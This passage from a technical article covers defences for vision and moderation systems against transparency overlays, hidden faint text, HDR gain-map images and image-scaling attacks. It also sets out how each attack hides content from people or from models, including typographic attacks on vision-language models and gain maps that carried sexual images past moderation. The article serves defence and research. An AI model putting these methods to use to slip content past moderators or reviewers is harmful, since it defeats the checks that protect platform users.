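# Defending deployed vision systems against transparent overlays, hidden text and other simple image manipulations

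## How simple manipulations reach a deployed vision system

A vision system is software that takes an image and returns a judgement about it, such as a label like "cat", a list of the objects in the scene, the words on a sign, or a score for how likely the picture is to break a website's rules. Many companies rent one from a provider such as Google, Microsoft or Amazon, send it images over the internet and act on the answers. Websites screen uploads for weapons and nudity this way, and often no person looks at a picture unless the software flags it.

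Most research on fooling vision systems concerns norm-bounded attacks, in which an optimisation program changes many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. These attacks take skill and usually either access to the model or a great many queries. Simple manipulations require none of these, because someone can make them in an ordinary image editor by laying a faint white patch over an object or typing a line of text in almost the background colour. A person who glances at the edited photograph sees the same thing as before, but the vision system may return a different answer.

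Whether a manipulation affects a deployed vision system depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. After an image is uploaded, several pieces of ordinary software open, convert and shrink it, and a manipulation can take effect at any of these steps.

### From uploaded file to answer

Suppose someone uploads a photograph 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high to a site that screens for weapons. The file holds compressed data, so the service first decodes it into a grid of pixels. *Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025) defines the vocabulary for PNG files, and it applies to most other formats too. Each pixel has three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The red numbers make up the red channel, and likewise for the other two colours. In the usual 8-bit image, each number runs from 0 to 255, so three zeros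 make black and three 255s make white.

A PNG file can also hold a fourth channel, the alpha channel, which gives each pixel's opacity from zero (fully transparent) to a maximum (fully opaque). JPEG, the format of most photographs on the web, has no alpha channel.

Most image models accept three channels, not four, so the service must either flatten the image, by blending it onto a fixed background colour to make it opaque, or discard the alpha channel and keep the colours stored underneath. In *AlphaDog*, a study of this step as a security hole, Xia and Chen (2025) examined 80 open-source models and 20 commercial services and found that 98 of the 100 discard the alpha channel. Often nobody seems to have chosen this deliberately. OpenCV, a popular image library, loads only the colour channels unless a programmer asks for more. TensorFlow and Pillow can load all four, but the programmers whose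 code Xia and Chen examined typically kept only the first three.

The system then resizes the image, since a model normally works at a fixed and rather small size. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, publishes the exact steps for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The software shrinks the image until its shorter side is 232 pixels, then cuts out a central square of 224 by 224. This reduces the photograph above from 12 million pixels to about 50,000 and removes roughly 30% of the scene, at the left and right edges, which a person looking at the upload can still see.

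The software then divides every value by 255 and normalises it, which means subtracting a typical value for that channel and dividing by a typical spread. For red, these are 0.485 and 0.229. Normalisation puts the values on the scale used in training, without hiding or adding anything in the image. The steps from decoding to normalisation are together called preprocessing, and they are not standardised. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* warns that the right steps vary between families of models and even between versions of one model, and that the wrong ones can produce incorrect outputs. Two services may therefore give their models noticeably different images from the same file.

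The model runs only at this point. A classifier produces a score for each of its labels, and the service converts the scores to something like probabilities. The service then makes a decision, usually by comparing a score with a threshold that the site's operator has picked. For example, it might block an upload if "weapon" scores above 0.8 and let it through otherwise. A manipulation could then get a photo of a gun through by lowering its "weapon" score from 0.85 to 0.75, without making the model mistake the gun for another object.

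Some vision systems output text or a score instead of a label. Optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts text from images, and moderation services use it to find slurs, phone numbers and similar content. Vision-language models take both images and text as input. Some answer questions about a picture, as chatbots that accept photographs do, and others score how well a caption matches an image. Words inside a picture can influence both kinds of vision-language model, sometimes so strongly that the answer follows the words instead of the object in the photograph. Researchers call this a typographic attack.

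### The blending formula

One formula covers both an overlay that somebody adds in an editor and the way a browser displays a partly transparent file:

P = αC + (1−α)B

Here C is the colour of the upper layer, B is the colour beneath it, α is the upper layer's opacity from 0 to 1, and P is the resulting colour. The software calculates P separately for red, green and blue.

A dark, slightly blue pixel on the barrel of a gun might have red, green and blue values of 60, 70 and 80. White is 255 in every channel, so a white overlay at 40% opacity changes the red value to 0.4 × 255 + 0.6 × 60 = 138. Green rises to 144 and blue to 150, which makes the pixel a medium grey. After normalisation for ResNet-50, the red value rises from −1.09 to 0.25.

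The overlay also reduces contrast. If the neighbouring pixel had a red value of 110, the overlay raises it to 168, and the gap between the two pixels shrinks from 50 to 30. A layer of uniform colour multiplies every difference between neighbouring pixels by 1−α. The gun's edges stay in place, which is presumably why people still recognise it, but they are all weaker. A classifier trained on few images of washed-out guns may well give this one a lower score.

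A second way to put the same grey pixel on a screen is to leave the stored colour at 60, 70, 80 and set the pixel's own alpha value to 0.6. The photograph is then the upper layer and the web page the lower one, so a browser with a white page computes a red value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 255 = 138, as before. The two files look the same in the browser, but a service that discards the alpha channel receives the grey pixel from the first and the original dark pixel from the second. The second file may also look different in other software. Xia and Chen list the background of the Windows 10 Photos app as a dark grey of 64, which would give a red value of 62 instead of the browser's 138.

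These sums use the stored numbers directly, but Adler and colleagues specify that programs should apply the same equation to light intensities, which relate to the stored numbers by a curve. With the usual curve for web images, the red value is about 175, much lighter than 138. So two programs that both use a white background can still compute different values for the same pixel.

### Three kinds of manipulation

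The viewer's picture is the pixels that a person gets on a screen, and the model's picture is the pixels that reach the model. Separating the two gives three kinds of simple manipulation, and a defence against one kind generally does little against the other two.

In the first kind of manipulation, the model receives a different picture from the one a person sees, although both come from the same file. The most straightforward method uses the alpha channel, which stores transparency. Xia and Chen built files that show one photograph to a person and another to a system that ignores transparency. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the idea to video with an attack called α-Cloak, which depends on video players that apply transparency and object detectors that discard it. Both versions work only in grey images or grey regions, because an alpha value scales red, green and blue equally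 and cannot turn one hue into another. Image-scaling attacks are also of this kind, since the altered image shows different content once software shrinks it. A better model would not help in any of these cases, because the model has made no mistake about the picture it received. The remedy is for the service to decode and resize images so that the model's picture matches the viewer's.

In the second kind, the two pictures are the same and the change is part of the pixels. The white layer at 40% opacity is an example once somebody saves it into a JPEG, because a person can still recognise what is underneath and the model cannot. Colour changes also belong here. An early study, *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), used 100 photographs of cats to test commercial classifiers against such edits, including one that keeps a single colour channel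 and empties the other two. The study's defence against that edit was to check whether only one channel holds any data, then either treat the upload as cheating or convert it to a plain grey image. This works only if the edit leaves an obvious trace. A pale patch is much less obvious as a sign of editing, since fog, glare and faded prints often produce pale patches too.

The third kind is text that OCR or a vision-language model can read easily but people miss, for example because the letters are tiny or nearly the same colour as the background. The machine's reading is, in a narrow sense, the better one, because the text is in the image. The defender has to work out whether a person would have noticed the text and, if not, what the system should do with it.

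These kinds can overlap. Text that appears only after an image is shrunk belongs to both the first and the third, and a service would need either to resize more carefully or to run its text check on the smaller image. A defender can still usually classify a puzzling upload by looking at the model's version of the image, the pixel array just before normalisation. If the gun is missing or the words are different there, preprocessing caused the problem.

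### Borkar and Chen's test of four services

Borkar and Chen (2021) tested both see-through images and faint text on commercial services in *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples*, a workshop paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. They objected that earlier tests of such services had covered only typical adversarial attacks, which use computed noise, and had overlooked what someone with no training could do.

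Results like theirs are reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of images handled correctly before a manipulation that the system handles wrongly after it. The 2019 study of cat photographs counted a success whenever a service's top label for an altered image was not "cat". That rule would also count a photograph the service had already got wrong unless the researchers allowed for it, so the study also reports how each service labelled the originals.

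For the see-through images, Borkar and Chen used 50 pictures of weapons for each service. They needed only two to five queries, where a query means submitting one image and reading one answer. Attacks that use computed noise can take hundreds or thousands of queries. The table gives the rates Borkar and Chen reported and the number of images each rate implies. The last column gives a 95% Wilson interval, which shows how far chance alone could have moved a result on 50 images.

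| Service | Reported success rate | Images out of 50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 52% | 26 | 39–65% |
| Google Cloud Vision | 36% | 18 | 24–50% |
| Sightengine | 9% | 4.5 | 4–20% |
| PicPurify | 2% | 1 | 0.4–10.5% |

Azure's and Google's rates are close enough that the difference could be chance. The same is true of Sightengine and PicPurify, two companies that specialise in content moderation. The gap between the two large general services and the two specialists is too wide to be chance. Sightengine's 9% in the table cannot be right as it stands, because 9% of 50 images is four and a half. Perhaps Sightengine recognised only about 45 of the unaltered weapons and missed four of those once they were altered, which would round to 9%. That would fit the definition of an attack success rate, but it is a guess.

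The success rates also depend on the number of queries, since an attacker who can try five versions of an image and keep the one that works will succeed more often than one who gets a single try. If the five tries were independent, a success rate of about 14% on each would be enough to produce a 52% rate overall. Tries on the same photograph are surely not independent, so the true rate for a single upload is probably higher than 14%, but a service that limits retries could still expect a lower success rate than the table shows.

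It is harder to establish exactly what images the services received. Borkar and Chen report an average "transparency percentage" for each service. The tool they used suggests that this figure measures the range of colours removed, rather than how see-through the whole picture was. Browserling's *JPG Transparency Maker* is a free web page that makes a colour chosen by the user transparent, and its percentage sets how many similar colours are also removed. At 0% only the exact colour disappears, while at 10% or 20% many neighbouring tones disappear too. A 20% setting might therefore remove a few specks from one photograph and most of the gun from another.

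The two readings imply different files. If the percentage was opacity, the authors may have mixed a pale layer into an ordinary opaque photograph, in which case every service received the picture that people saw. If it was a range of colours, the tool's output almost certainly carried an alpha channel. Browserling says that a sister tool, *delete background from jpg*, produces PNG files because JPEG cannot hold transparency. These descriptions date from several years after the experiment, and the tool may have worked differently in 2021. The authors may also have flattened the files, or taken screenshots of them, before uploading.

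If the uploads carried an alpha channel and the services treated it in 2021 as Xia and Chen later found, Google Cloud Vision would have blended the image onto a white background. Its model would have received roughly what a person saw in a browser, and the 36% would be a real failure on a picture with white gaps. Azure would have discarded the alpha channel, so its model would have received whatever colours the file still held beneath the transparent pixels. If those were the original colours, Azure's model received the untouched photograph, and it is hard to explain why half of the weapons got past it.

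However, the original colours may not have survived. Browserling's *JPEG to PNG Converter*, another tool in the same family, runs entirely inside the browser, and such tools commonly draw images on a surface called a canvas. In *More ImageData issues*, a 2008 discussion on WHATWG's web-standards mailing list, Oliver Hunt of Apple pointed out that some browsers store canvas colours already multiplied by alpha. Where alpha is zero, the stored colour is also zero and the original cannot be recovered. A service that then dropped the alpha channel would process black patches where a person saw white ones. Azure's 52% is compatible with this, and equally with opaque uploads or with Azure having handled transparency differently at the time. It does not fit well with Azure having discarded the alpha channel from a photograph whose original colours were intact.

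Even this much can't be inferred about Sightengine and PicPurify, because Xia and Chen examined neither. The two services' low rates may mean that specialist moderation models cope well with damaged pictures of weapons. Alternatively, both companies' software may have dropped the alpha channel and the colours underneath may have survived, so that the models were scoring undamaged photographs. The table's ranking could therefore reflect differences between the four models or between their file decoders, and nobody can tell which without the uploaded files. Anyone who still has those files could quickly find out by checking for an alpha channel and looking at the colours beneath it.

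The second experiment does not have this difficulty. Borkar and Chen placed faint text in 40 images and gave them to Google's OCR, which read text that hurried viewers had missed in 36 of them (90%). With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. The human half of the comparison is weak. Borkar and Chen describe the viewers as "time-limited" but don't report how many people took part, how long each image stayed on the screen, or whether anyone had told them to look for text. People who have half a second and no warning miss many things that a moderator with ten seconds would catch. The experiment shows that OCR can extract text faint enough for a casual viewer to overlook, but not how often a careful viewer would overlook it.

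These results are dated, because the four services have had more than five years to change their models and preprocessing, and researchers have since tested commercial moderation services again. The paper still shows that a free web page and a few tries were enough to get pictures of weapons past two of the largest providers, whichever part of their systems failed.

Borkar and Chen left open whether adversarial training makes models more robust and which defences would work. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images until it classifies them correctly.

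A check can lower the attack success rate and still harm honest users by blocking their images. For example, a filter that blocked every picture with a pale patch would stop most white overlays, but it would also block many ordinary photographs of snow. The false-positive rate measures this harm as the share of unmanipulated images that a check wrongly flags. On a site with a million honest uploads a day, a false-positive rate of 1% would block or delay 10,000 of them, probably far more than the number of real attacks.

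A test should also include an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defence and adjusts the manipulation to it. Anyone who learns that a filter detects white patches can switch to beige ones in a few seconds. A check that catches 95% of a fixed collection of old overlays may catch far fewer of those made by people who have read how it works.

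## Giving the model the same picture that people see: transparency and HDR

The appearance of an image with an alpha channel depends on the background behind it. The file stores colours and opacities, and the program that displays the image supplies a background and blends the image with it. For example, a pixel with a stored grey of 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and an opacity of 0.4 appears on a white page as 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, a pale grey, and on a black page as 0.2, which is close to black. A model whose software discards the alpha channel receives the stored 0.5. The table also includes two desktop programs, with the background greys that Xia and Chen list for them.

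| Where the file ends up | Background | Resulting grey |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser with a white page | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Preview on a Mac | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Photos on Windows 10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Page or video player with a black background | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Model that discards the alpha channel | none | 0.50 |

When a pixel with opacity α is placed over two different backgrounds, its displayed colour changes by (1−α) times the difference between them. An opaque pixel therefore looks the same on any background, while a nearly transparent one shows almost exactly the colour behind it.

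A stored black at an opacity of 0.2 also comes out as 0.8 on white. Two neighbouring pixels can thus look identical in a browser while the model receives mid-grey for one and black for the other. Across a million pixels, these differences can encode a second photograph. A white background can only lighten a stored colour, so the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. On a black background, it must be at least as light. The trick also works only in grey, for the reason given earlier.

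### What researchers have hidden with transparency

In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) hid a photograph of the Apollo 11 moon landing under another picture and gave the file to sixteen vision systems, including ChatGPT's vision model, an object detector and several captioning models. All sixteen responded only to the hidden photograph. They report a low success rate when the viewer's background was not light, because people could then begin to see the hidden layer.

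They also trained a small classifier on two sets of aeroplane pictures that looked the same to people, but the pictures in one set had a mushroom cloud hidden underneath. The classifier told the sets apart with 100% accuracy. Anyone who collects training images from the web therefore needs to treat them as carefully as user uploads.

Xia and Chen ran a much larger test for their AlphaDog attack, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried 6,500 images on the 100 systems mentioned earlier, and 98 of those discarded the alpha channel. Of the other two, Google's Bard blended the image onto black and Google Cloud Vision blended it onto white. In one example, people saw a 20 mph speed limit, but ChatGPT read 75. In another, people saw Joe Biden, but Amazon's Rekognition identified Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence.

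Xia and Chen report a success rate of 100%, which follows from how the attacked systems decode images. A system that drops the alpha channel gives its model a clean photograph of whatever the attacker stored, and the model labels that photograph correctly. The figure of 98 out of 100 is therefore more informative.

Their evidence about human viewers is weaker. All twenty participants recognised the visible picture, and none noticed anything odd. On grey backgrounds, however, Xia and Chen accept any mean squared difference from the intended picture below 0.08. A value near that limit means a typical error of about 0.28 per pixel, more than a quarter of the range from black to white. Part of this error is probably an overall darkening that nobody would mistake for a second picture, but the disguise still seems imperfect.

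α-Cloak, the video version in *Can You Trust What You See?*, had to allow for different backgrounds. VLC and QuickTime play video on black, YouTube and Google Drive on grey, and the iPhone's Photos app on white. The study fused pairs of driving videos and ran five object detectors on the results. It then scored how well the boxes that each detector drew overlapped the true positions of objects in the two source videos. The average score was 44% for the hidden video and 8% for the visible one, and the hidden video came out ahead every time.

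The study also tested Open-VCLIP, a model that matches video to labels, on 6,660 fused clips. Open-VCLIP ranked the hidden clip's label first in 71.56% of cases and the visible clip's label first in 0.06%. The paper's text gives a figure of over 90% for the hidden clip's label, but that is how often the label appeared in the top five. The shortfall from 100% is more likely due to Open-VCLIP misjudging some of the grey clips, as it might have done without any attack, than to some of the visible video getting through.

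### One flattened copy for everyone

*Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Language and Vision-Based AI Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2024) argued that simple patches could not fix this weakness and that developers would have to retrain their models and change their architecture. That seems wrong, since the fault lies in the few lines of code that choose which picture to send to the model. Their later paper, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems* (Noever and McKee, 2025), listed flattening among the possible defences.

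A service can close the gap as follows:

1. Reject file formats that the service does not need, judging by the file's contents, since anyone can rename a PNG to end in ".jpg". A site for photographs may need only JPEG, which has no alpha channel. PNG is the hardest format to give up. All the systems that Xia and Chen tested accepted it, whereas Amazon's, for one, accepted none of TIFF, WebP, SVG and GIF.
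2. Decode the upload once, with one library, and apply any rotation that the file's metadata calls for. Refuse files that the library cannot open.
3. Blend the decoded image onto an opaque background.
4. Write the blended pixels to a new file in a format without transparency, and copy no extra layers across from the original.
5. Store the new file, send it to the model and show it to people, including in thumbnails, downloads and the moderators' own tools. If the service has to keep the original, it should keep it where nobody will view it as though it were the checked picture.

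Many services will be tempted to flatten the image for the model but publish the original PNG, which can still look different to visitors. If the service flattens onto white, the model and a visitor with a white page both get 0.80 for the pixel in the table. A visitor who downloads the file and opens it in Windows 10 Photos gets 0.35, and one with a black page gets 0.20. No single background chosen for the model can match all of these views.

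Xia and Chen show that the picture a model receives can differ from the one people see whenever the model's background is not among those that people use. They made 500 of their images for systems that blend the alpha channel instead of dropping it. *Can You Trust What You See?* recommends compositing each video frame onto black before detection, on the grounds that players do the same. However, the paper lists YouTube and Google Drive as having grey backgrounds, so viewers there would see a different picture from the one the detector receives. The paper reports no test of this defence.

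Blending has to come before the change of format. Some software converts a transparent PNG to a JPEG by discarding the alpha channel and keeping the stored colours. This also closes the security gap if everyone then gets the JPEG, because people see the picture the attacker meant to hide from them. But it would spoil some honest users' images. A logo whose transparent surroundings are stored as black would appear on a black rectangle, and if the logo itself is black, only the rectangle would be visible.

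Decoders can disagree even on files that nobody has manipulated, which supports the advice to decode only once. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) ran two small compatibility checks on twelve JPEG decoders. In the first, eleven decoders opened all 276 WhatsApp photographs whose files contained an unusual empty marker, and one opened none. In the second, only three decoders converted a single valid JPEG with four colour components into an ordinary three-channel image. A service that uses one decoder for its classifier and another for its web pages will eventually publish a file that its classifier could not read.

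Rotation caused a subtler problem in *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026). Phones often store a photograph sideways and record its correct orientation in the metadata. The researchers' loading code ignored that metadata, so their altered image came out sideways, while other tools loaded the original upright. They mistook the mismatch for a trait of Google's Gemini and based two experiments on it in an early draft before finding the error in their code. A moderation team investigating odd classifications could make the same mistake.

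Flattening an image takes one blend per pixel, far less computation than running a model. The main drawback, as Noever and McKee (2025) note, is the loss of legitimate transparency. Stickers, logos and product cut-outs get a solid background, and a white logo flattened onto white disappears. The service can keep the logo visible by choosing a contrasting background for each image. This creates no new difference between what people see and what the model sees, provided that both get the flattened image.

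Some services, such as sticker libraries, can't give up transparency. They can at least classify each image on every background that their own pages use. A pixel's value on any grey is a weighted average of its values on white and on black, so the contrast between two neighbouring pixels is never stronger on grey than on both white and black. Checking white and black is therefore a good test, but it isn't conclusive, because an object might still stand out more on grey if the clutter around it happened to cancel out there.

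For human reviewers, Noever and McKee suggest switching rapidly between backgrounds to expose hidden content. They base this on a fictional attack exercise and give no measurements, but the arithmetic supports it. A pixel's values on white and on black differ by exactly 1−α, so anything transparent must flicker. Xia and Chen likewise find no algebraic way to keep the disguise for a model that drops the alpha channel when the thumbnail is on white and the full-size viewer is on black. Harmless transparent logos would flicker too, so the reviewer would still have to judge what the flicker means. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to Office documents, rendering each one in several programs and flagging any region where the results differ.

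### Xia and Chen's histogram detector

A service might also want to detect attempts at this, or might be unable to change how its supplier decodes images. For these cases, Xia and Chen built a detector that compares brightness histograms, which count how many pixels have each of the 256 possible grey levels.

The detector first drops the alpha channel to recover the picture that a model that ignores transparency would receive. Because the attacker's intended background is unknown, the detector then blends the file onto each of the 256 greys, which gives 256 candidates for the picture that people see. It measures how much each candidate's histogram overlaps with that of the first picture, and flags the file if any overlap is below 5%.

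This works because of the limit on brightness described earlier. If the viewer's background is white, the hidden picture must be darker than the visible one throughout, so a well-disguised file keeps the two in separate ranges of grey. In Xia and Chen's example of a dog hidden under a cat, the dog's outline already showed when the ranges overlapped by 5%, and the dog was clearly visible at 20%. They conclude that an attacker who raises the overlap to escape the detector also reveals the hidden picture to human viewers.

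Xia and Chen tested the detector on 1,000 ordinary PNG files and 1,000 attack images, and it made no errors. With no false alarms in 1,000 files, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, which would mean 4,000 false alarms a day on a site that receives a million PNG files a day. The result also depends on how many of the ordinary files had transparent pixels, which Xia and Chen do not report. An opaque PNG looks the same with or without its alpha channel, so its overlap is 100% and it passes automatically.

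The detector can flag a harmless logo as an attack. Suppose a black logo covers 3% of an otherwise transparent canvas, and the software that made it stored the transparent pixels as black too, as many programs do. Dropping the alpha channel gives an all-black picture, while blending onto white gives one that is 97% white and 3% black. If overlap means the share of pixels that the two histograms have in common, the overlap is 3%, so the detector flags the logo.

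The detector would have flagged the file even if the software had stored the transparent pixels as white. Blending onto white would then give full overlap, but blending onto black would bring it down to 3% again, and the detector flags a file on its lowest score. Any solid mark on a transparent canvas of uniform stored colour will fail in this way if it covers less than 5% of the canvas, and signatures, line icons and watermarks are often that sparse. The detector correctly identifies a file that would reach a model as a black rectangle if the alpha channel were dropped, but a flag doesn't show that the user intended an attack. It is therefore better to respond to an alarm by flattening the image than by blocking the user.

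The opposite error, missing an attack, also looks possible. In Xia and Chen's speed-limit example, the hidden change sits in one grey part of a colour street scene. If the sign fills 2% of the picture, the other 98% is opaque and identical in both versions, so the overlap is at least 98%, far above the threshold. The attack images in their test paired whole photographs, so the test would not have revealed this. Counting only the pixels that are partly or wholly transparent should catch the sign, but it would make the problem with logos worse. The overlap would fall to zero for the 3% logo, and also for a logo covering half the canvas.

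Xia and Chen do not report the detector's running time. The detector computes 256 blends and 256 histograms for each upload, while flattening takes one blend and doesn't require deciding whether the image is malicious. A service that controls its own decoding would do better to flatten every image and use the detector, if at all, only for logging.

### HDR gain maps

Restricting uploads to JPEG blocks attacks that use alpha transparency, but JPEG files can now contain an extra layer. High dynamic range (HDR) screens can show highlights much brighter than ordinary white. To use this range, a phone can save a standard dynamic range (SDR) base picture with a gain map, an auxiliary image that specifies how much a suitable display should brighten or darken each pixel of the base. Software that does not recognise the gain map shows only the base, so the file still works in older programs. Android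 and Apple devices both use gain maps, and Instagram and Threads support them.

Normally the two versions show the same scene, one with brighter highlights, but the format does not enforce this. A gain map can hold separate values for red, green and blue, so the HDR version can be an unrelated full-colour picture, which is not possible with an alpha channel. How much of the map a display applies depends on its headroom, the ratio of its maximum brightness to its current brightness for ordinary white. Headroom changes with screen brightness and surrounding light, so even one phone can show the same file differently at different times.

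Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, measured how this affects automated screening. They chose 100 sexual images that six commercial moderation services all flagged when they received them as ordinary pictures. They stored each image as the HDR version of a file whose base image was harmless. None of the six services flagged any of the files. Nine vision-language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, also missed all of them, because the harmful pixels never reached the models.

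The procedure for transparent files also works here. If the service decodes the base, writes those pixels to a new file and shows everyone that file, it removes both the gain map and the second picture. Shen and colleagues confirm that platforms remove the effect when they discard gain maps or convert uploads to SDR. Legitimate photographs also lose their HDR highlights, which a photo-sharing site may be unwilling to accept.

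A site that keeps HDR has to examine both versions of an image. Screening each one for banned content catches a pornographic HDR picture behind a harmless base, but it misses two harmless pictures that differ in an important detail, such as the email address on an invoice. Shen and colleagues therefore propose also checking that the two versions are consistent.

A plain comparison of pixels would fail, since a genuine HDR photograph is supposed to differ from its base in brightness. The check therefore puts both versions on a logarithmic scale and subtracts a blurred copy of the overall brightness, which removes smooth lightening and leaves edges, texture and colour. Around each pixel it then calculates

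d = 1 − (s_XY + η) / √((s_X² + η)(s_Y² + η))

where s_X² and s_Y² are the variances of the two processed versions in that neighbourhood, s_XY is their covariance, and η is a small constant. The fraction is close to a correlation, and the check treats negative values as zero. Where the two versions vary together, d is near 0. Where one has lettering and the other is blank, or the lettering differs, d rises towards 1. In areas that are flat in both, η keeps the fraction at about 1, so clear skies do not set off alarms.

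The file's score is the largest d anywhere in the picture, and the check flags scores above about 0.484. Taking the maximum prevents unchanged surroundings from averaging out a small alteration, as appears to happen with the histogram detector.

Shen and colleagues set the threshold on 220 harmless HDR images, 200 of which they had generated themselves, and then tested it on other files:

| Files | Flagged |
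|---|---|
| Whole picture replaced | 200 of 200 |
| Small edits, such as a changed price or email address | 200 of 200 |
| Grey pictures using a single-channel gain map | 200 of 200 |
| Unaltered HDR photographs from eight phone models | 1 of 134 |

One false alarm in 134 photographs is 0.75%, but with so few photographs the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 4%. If 100,000 HDR photographs arrived each day, there would be roughly 100 to 4,000 false alarms a day. All 134 photographs came straight from a camera. Edited photographs might trigger false alarms more often, for example if an app changes the base image without updating the gain map properly.

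The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, using their knowledge of the check to try to get 100 small lettering changes past it. One got through with the text still different in the two views. This is encouraging, although a determined outsider might find approaches that the check's designers did not. The researchers give no running time, but the check surely takes more computation than discarding the gain map, because it has to reconstruct the HDR picture and filter both versions.

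Relying on a more careful AI agent to handle the problem seems to take a lot of time and computation. Shen and colleagues gave each of five agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) 120 jobs that involved choosing suitable images for publication. Only DeepSeek's agent resisted most of the attacks (82 of 120). It rechecked images and inspected their metadata, averaging 42 tool calls and 7.8 minutes per job, while the other agents each averaged about a minute. Claude Code looked into a gain map in only two cases, after noticing that the files were unusually large.

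### How services handled transparency in 2026

For comparison, Shen and colleagues made AlphaDog versions of the same 100 images with the sexual content in the picture that people see. Eight of the nine vision-language models detected it in every file, while Grok 4.7 detected it in none. Of the six moderation services, only Tencent's detected it in every file. Those of OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba detected it in none.

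Three of the companies appear on both sides:

| Company | Moderation service | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Google | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Alibaba | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Shen and colleagues observed only the answers, but rates of exactly 0 and 100 suggest a difference in decoding, because a rule about the alpha channel applies to every file while a model's judgement would vary between pictures. Most vision-language models now seem to receive a flattened image. If a developer screens an upload with OpenAI's moderation service and then passes it to an OpenAI model, the two systems may therefore process different pictures from the same file.

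Progress since AlphaDog has been uneven. Xia and Chen found that ChatGPT and Tencent's service discarded the alpha channel. In the later test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and Tencent's moderation service caught every file, but OpenAI's moderation service missed them all. Google Cloud Vision seems to have got worse. Xia and Chen reported that it blended images onto white. If so, it should have received the visible picture and flagged it. Google may have changed its software since, or the part of the service that screens for explicit content may decode files differently from the part they tested. The University of Texas at San Antonio, where AlphaDog originated, announced in October 2024 that Chen and Xia were working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft on the problem (UTSA, 2024), but two years later the moderation services of all three companies missed every file.

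Customers of such a service can protect themselves by flattening images before sending them. They can also test how their supplier handles transparency, using a probe that Xia and Chen describe from the attacker's side. The probe is a fully transparent image whose stored colour is red, made with a tool that preserves the colour of transparent pixels. If the service answers "red", it discards the alpha channel, and if it answers "white" or "black", it blends the image onto a background of that colour. The probe takes one query, and customers should repeat it from time to time because a supplier can change its decoder without notice.

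## Resizing images without revealing hidden content

After flattening an upload, a service still has to shrink it. Shrinking the 4,000 by 3,000 photograph from earlier for a typical classifier removes more than 99% of its pixels, and some resizing methods ignore most of the original pixels when they compute the new ones. An image-scaling attack exploits this by changing only the pixels that the resizer will use, so that an image showing a cat at full size shows a dog when it reaches the model. Unlike the alpha transparency attack, this works on opaque, full-colour images.

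Researchers first described the attack in 2019. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traced it to the arithmetic of resizing.

### Which pixels a resizer reads

Shrinking a row of twelve pixels to three replaces each group of four pixels with one. Nearest-neighbour scaling does this by copying one pixel from each group and ignoring the other three. If every pixel in the row starts as a light grey of 200 and someone changes the three that will be copied to 20, the shrunken row is almost black, although nine of the twelve original pixels are still light.

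Area scaling averages all four pixels in a group. One dark pixel gives (20 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 4 = 155, which is still a light grey. To bring the average down to 20, the four values must add up to 80, so the attacker has to darken the entire group, and a person will see a dark row.

Bilinear scaling blends the two old pixels closest to the sampling point, and bicubic scaling blends four, with nearly all the weight on the middle two. Many libraries blend the same number of pixels however much the image shrinks. Anti-aliasing increases that number in proportion to the shrinking, so that every old pixel contributes. The table shows the effect on the middle one of the three new pixels when someone changes the most influential old pixels from 200 to 20. The bicubic row uses OpenCV's weights.

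| Method | Old pixels read | Result with one changed | Result with two changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | 2 | 110 | 20 |
| Bicubic, no anti-aliasing | 4 | 93 | 0 |
| Bilinear, anti-aliased | 8 | 161 | 121 |
| Area | 4 | 155 | 110 |

Bilinear scaling can be weaker than the table suggests. When an image shrinks by an odd whole-number factor, such as 3 or 5, each sampling point falls exactly on one original pixel. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) points out that bilinear scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow then effectively becomes nearest-neighbour scaling. An attacker can arrange this by choosing the size of the upload.

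In two dimensions the skipped share grows quickly. Quiring and colleagues bound the share r of source pixels that count at all by

r ≤ (σ_h σ_v) / (β_h β_v)

where β is the factor by which the picture shrinks and σ is the width of the range the method reads, each taken horizontally and vertically. Shrinking the photograph's shorter side from 3,000 pixels to 232 makes β about 12.9. Nearest-neighbour scaling then uses at most 0.6% of the pixels, bilinear 2.4% and bicubic 9.6%. Larger uploads give an attacker more untouched pixels to hide among.

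The name of a scaling method is a poor guide to its safety, because libraries implement the same method differently. In the versions that Quiring and colleagues inspected in 2020, bilinear scaling read a width of 2 pixels in OpenCV and TensorFlow, but twice the shrinking factor in Pillow, or about 26 pixels for this photograph. Pillow widened the range for every method except nearest-neighbour. Only area scaling covered the whole picture in all three libraries. A developer who replaces Pillow with OpenCV to save time, and keeps the setting "bilinear", may remove a protection without noticing. Libraries also change between versions, so testing the installed resizer is safer than trusting the documentation. To find which pixels it ignores, a developer can change one source pixel at a time in a small test image and check whether the output changes.

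Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked what they could see. In attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden images for reductions of more than a factor of five. They spotted the hidden image every time in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because those attacks had to alter so many pixels.

### Averaging the pixels or repairing them

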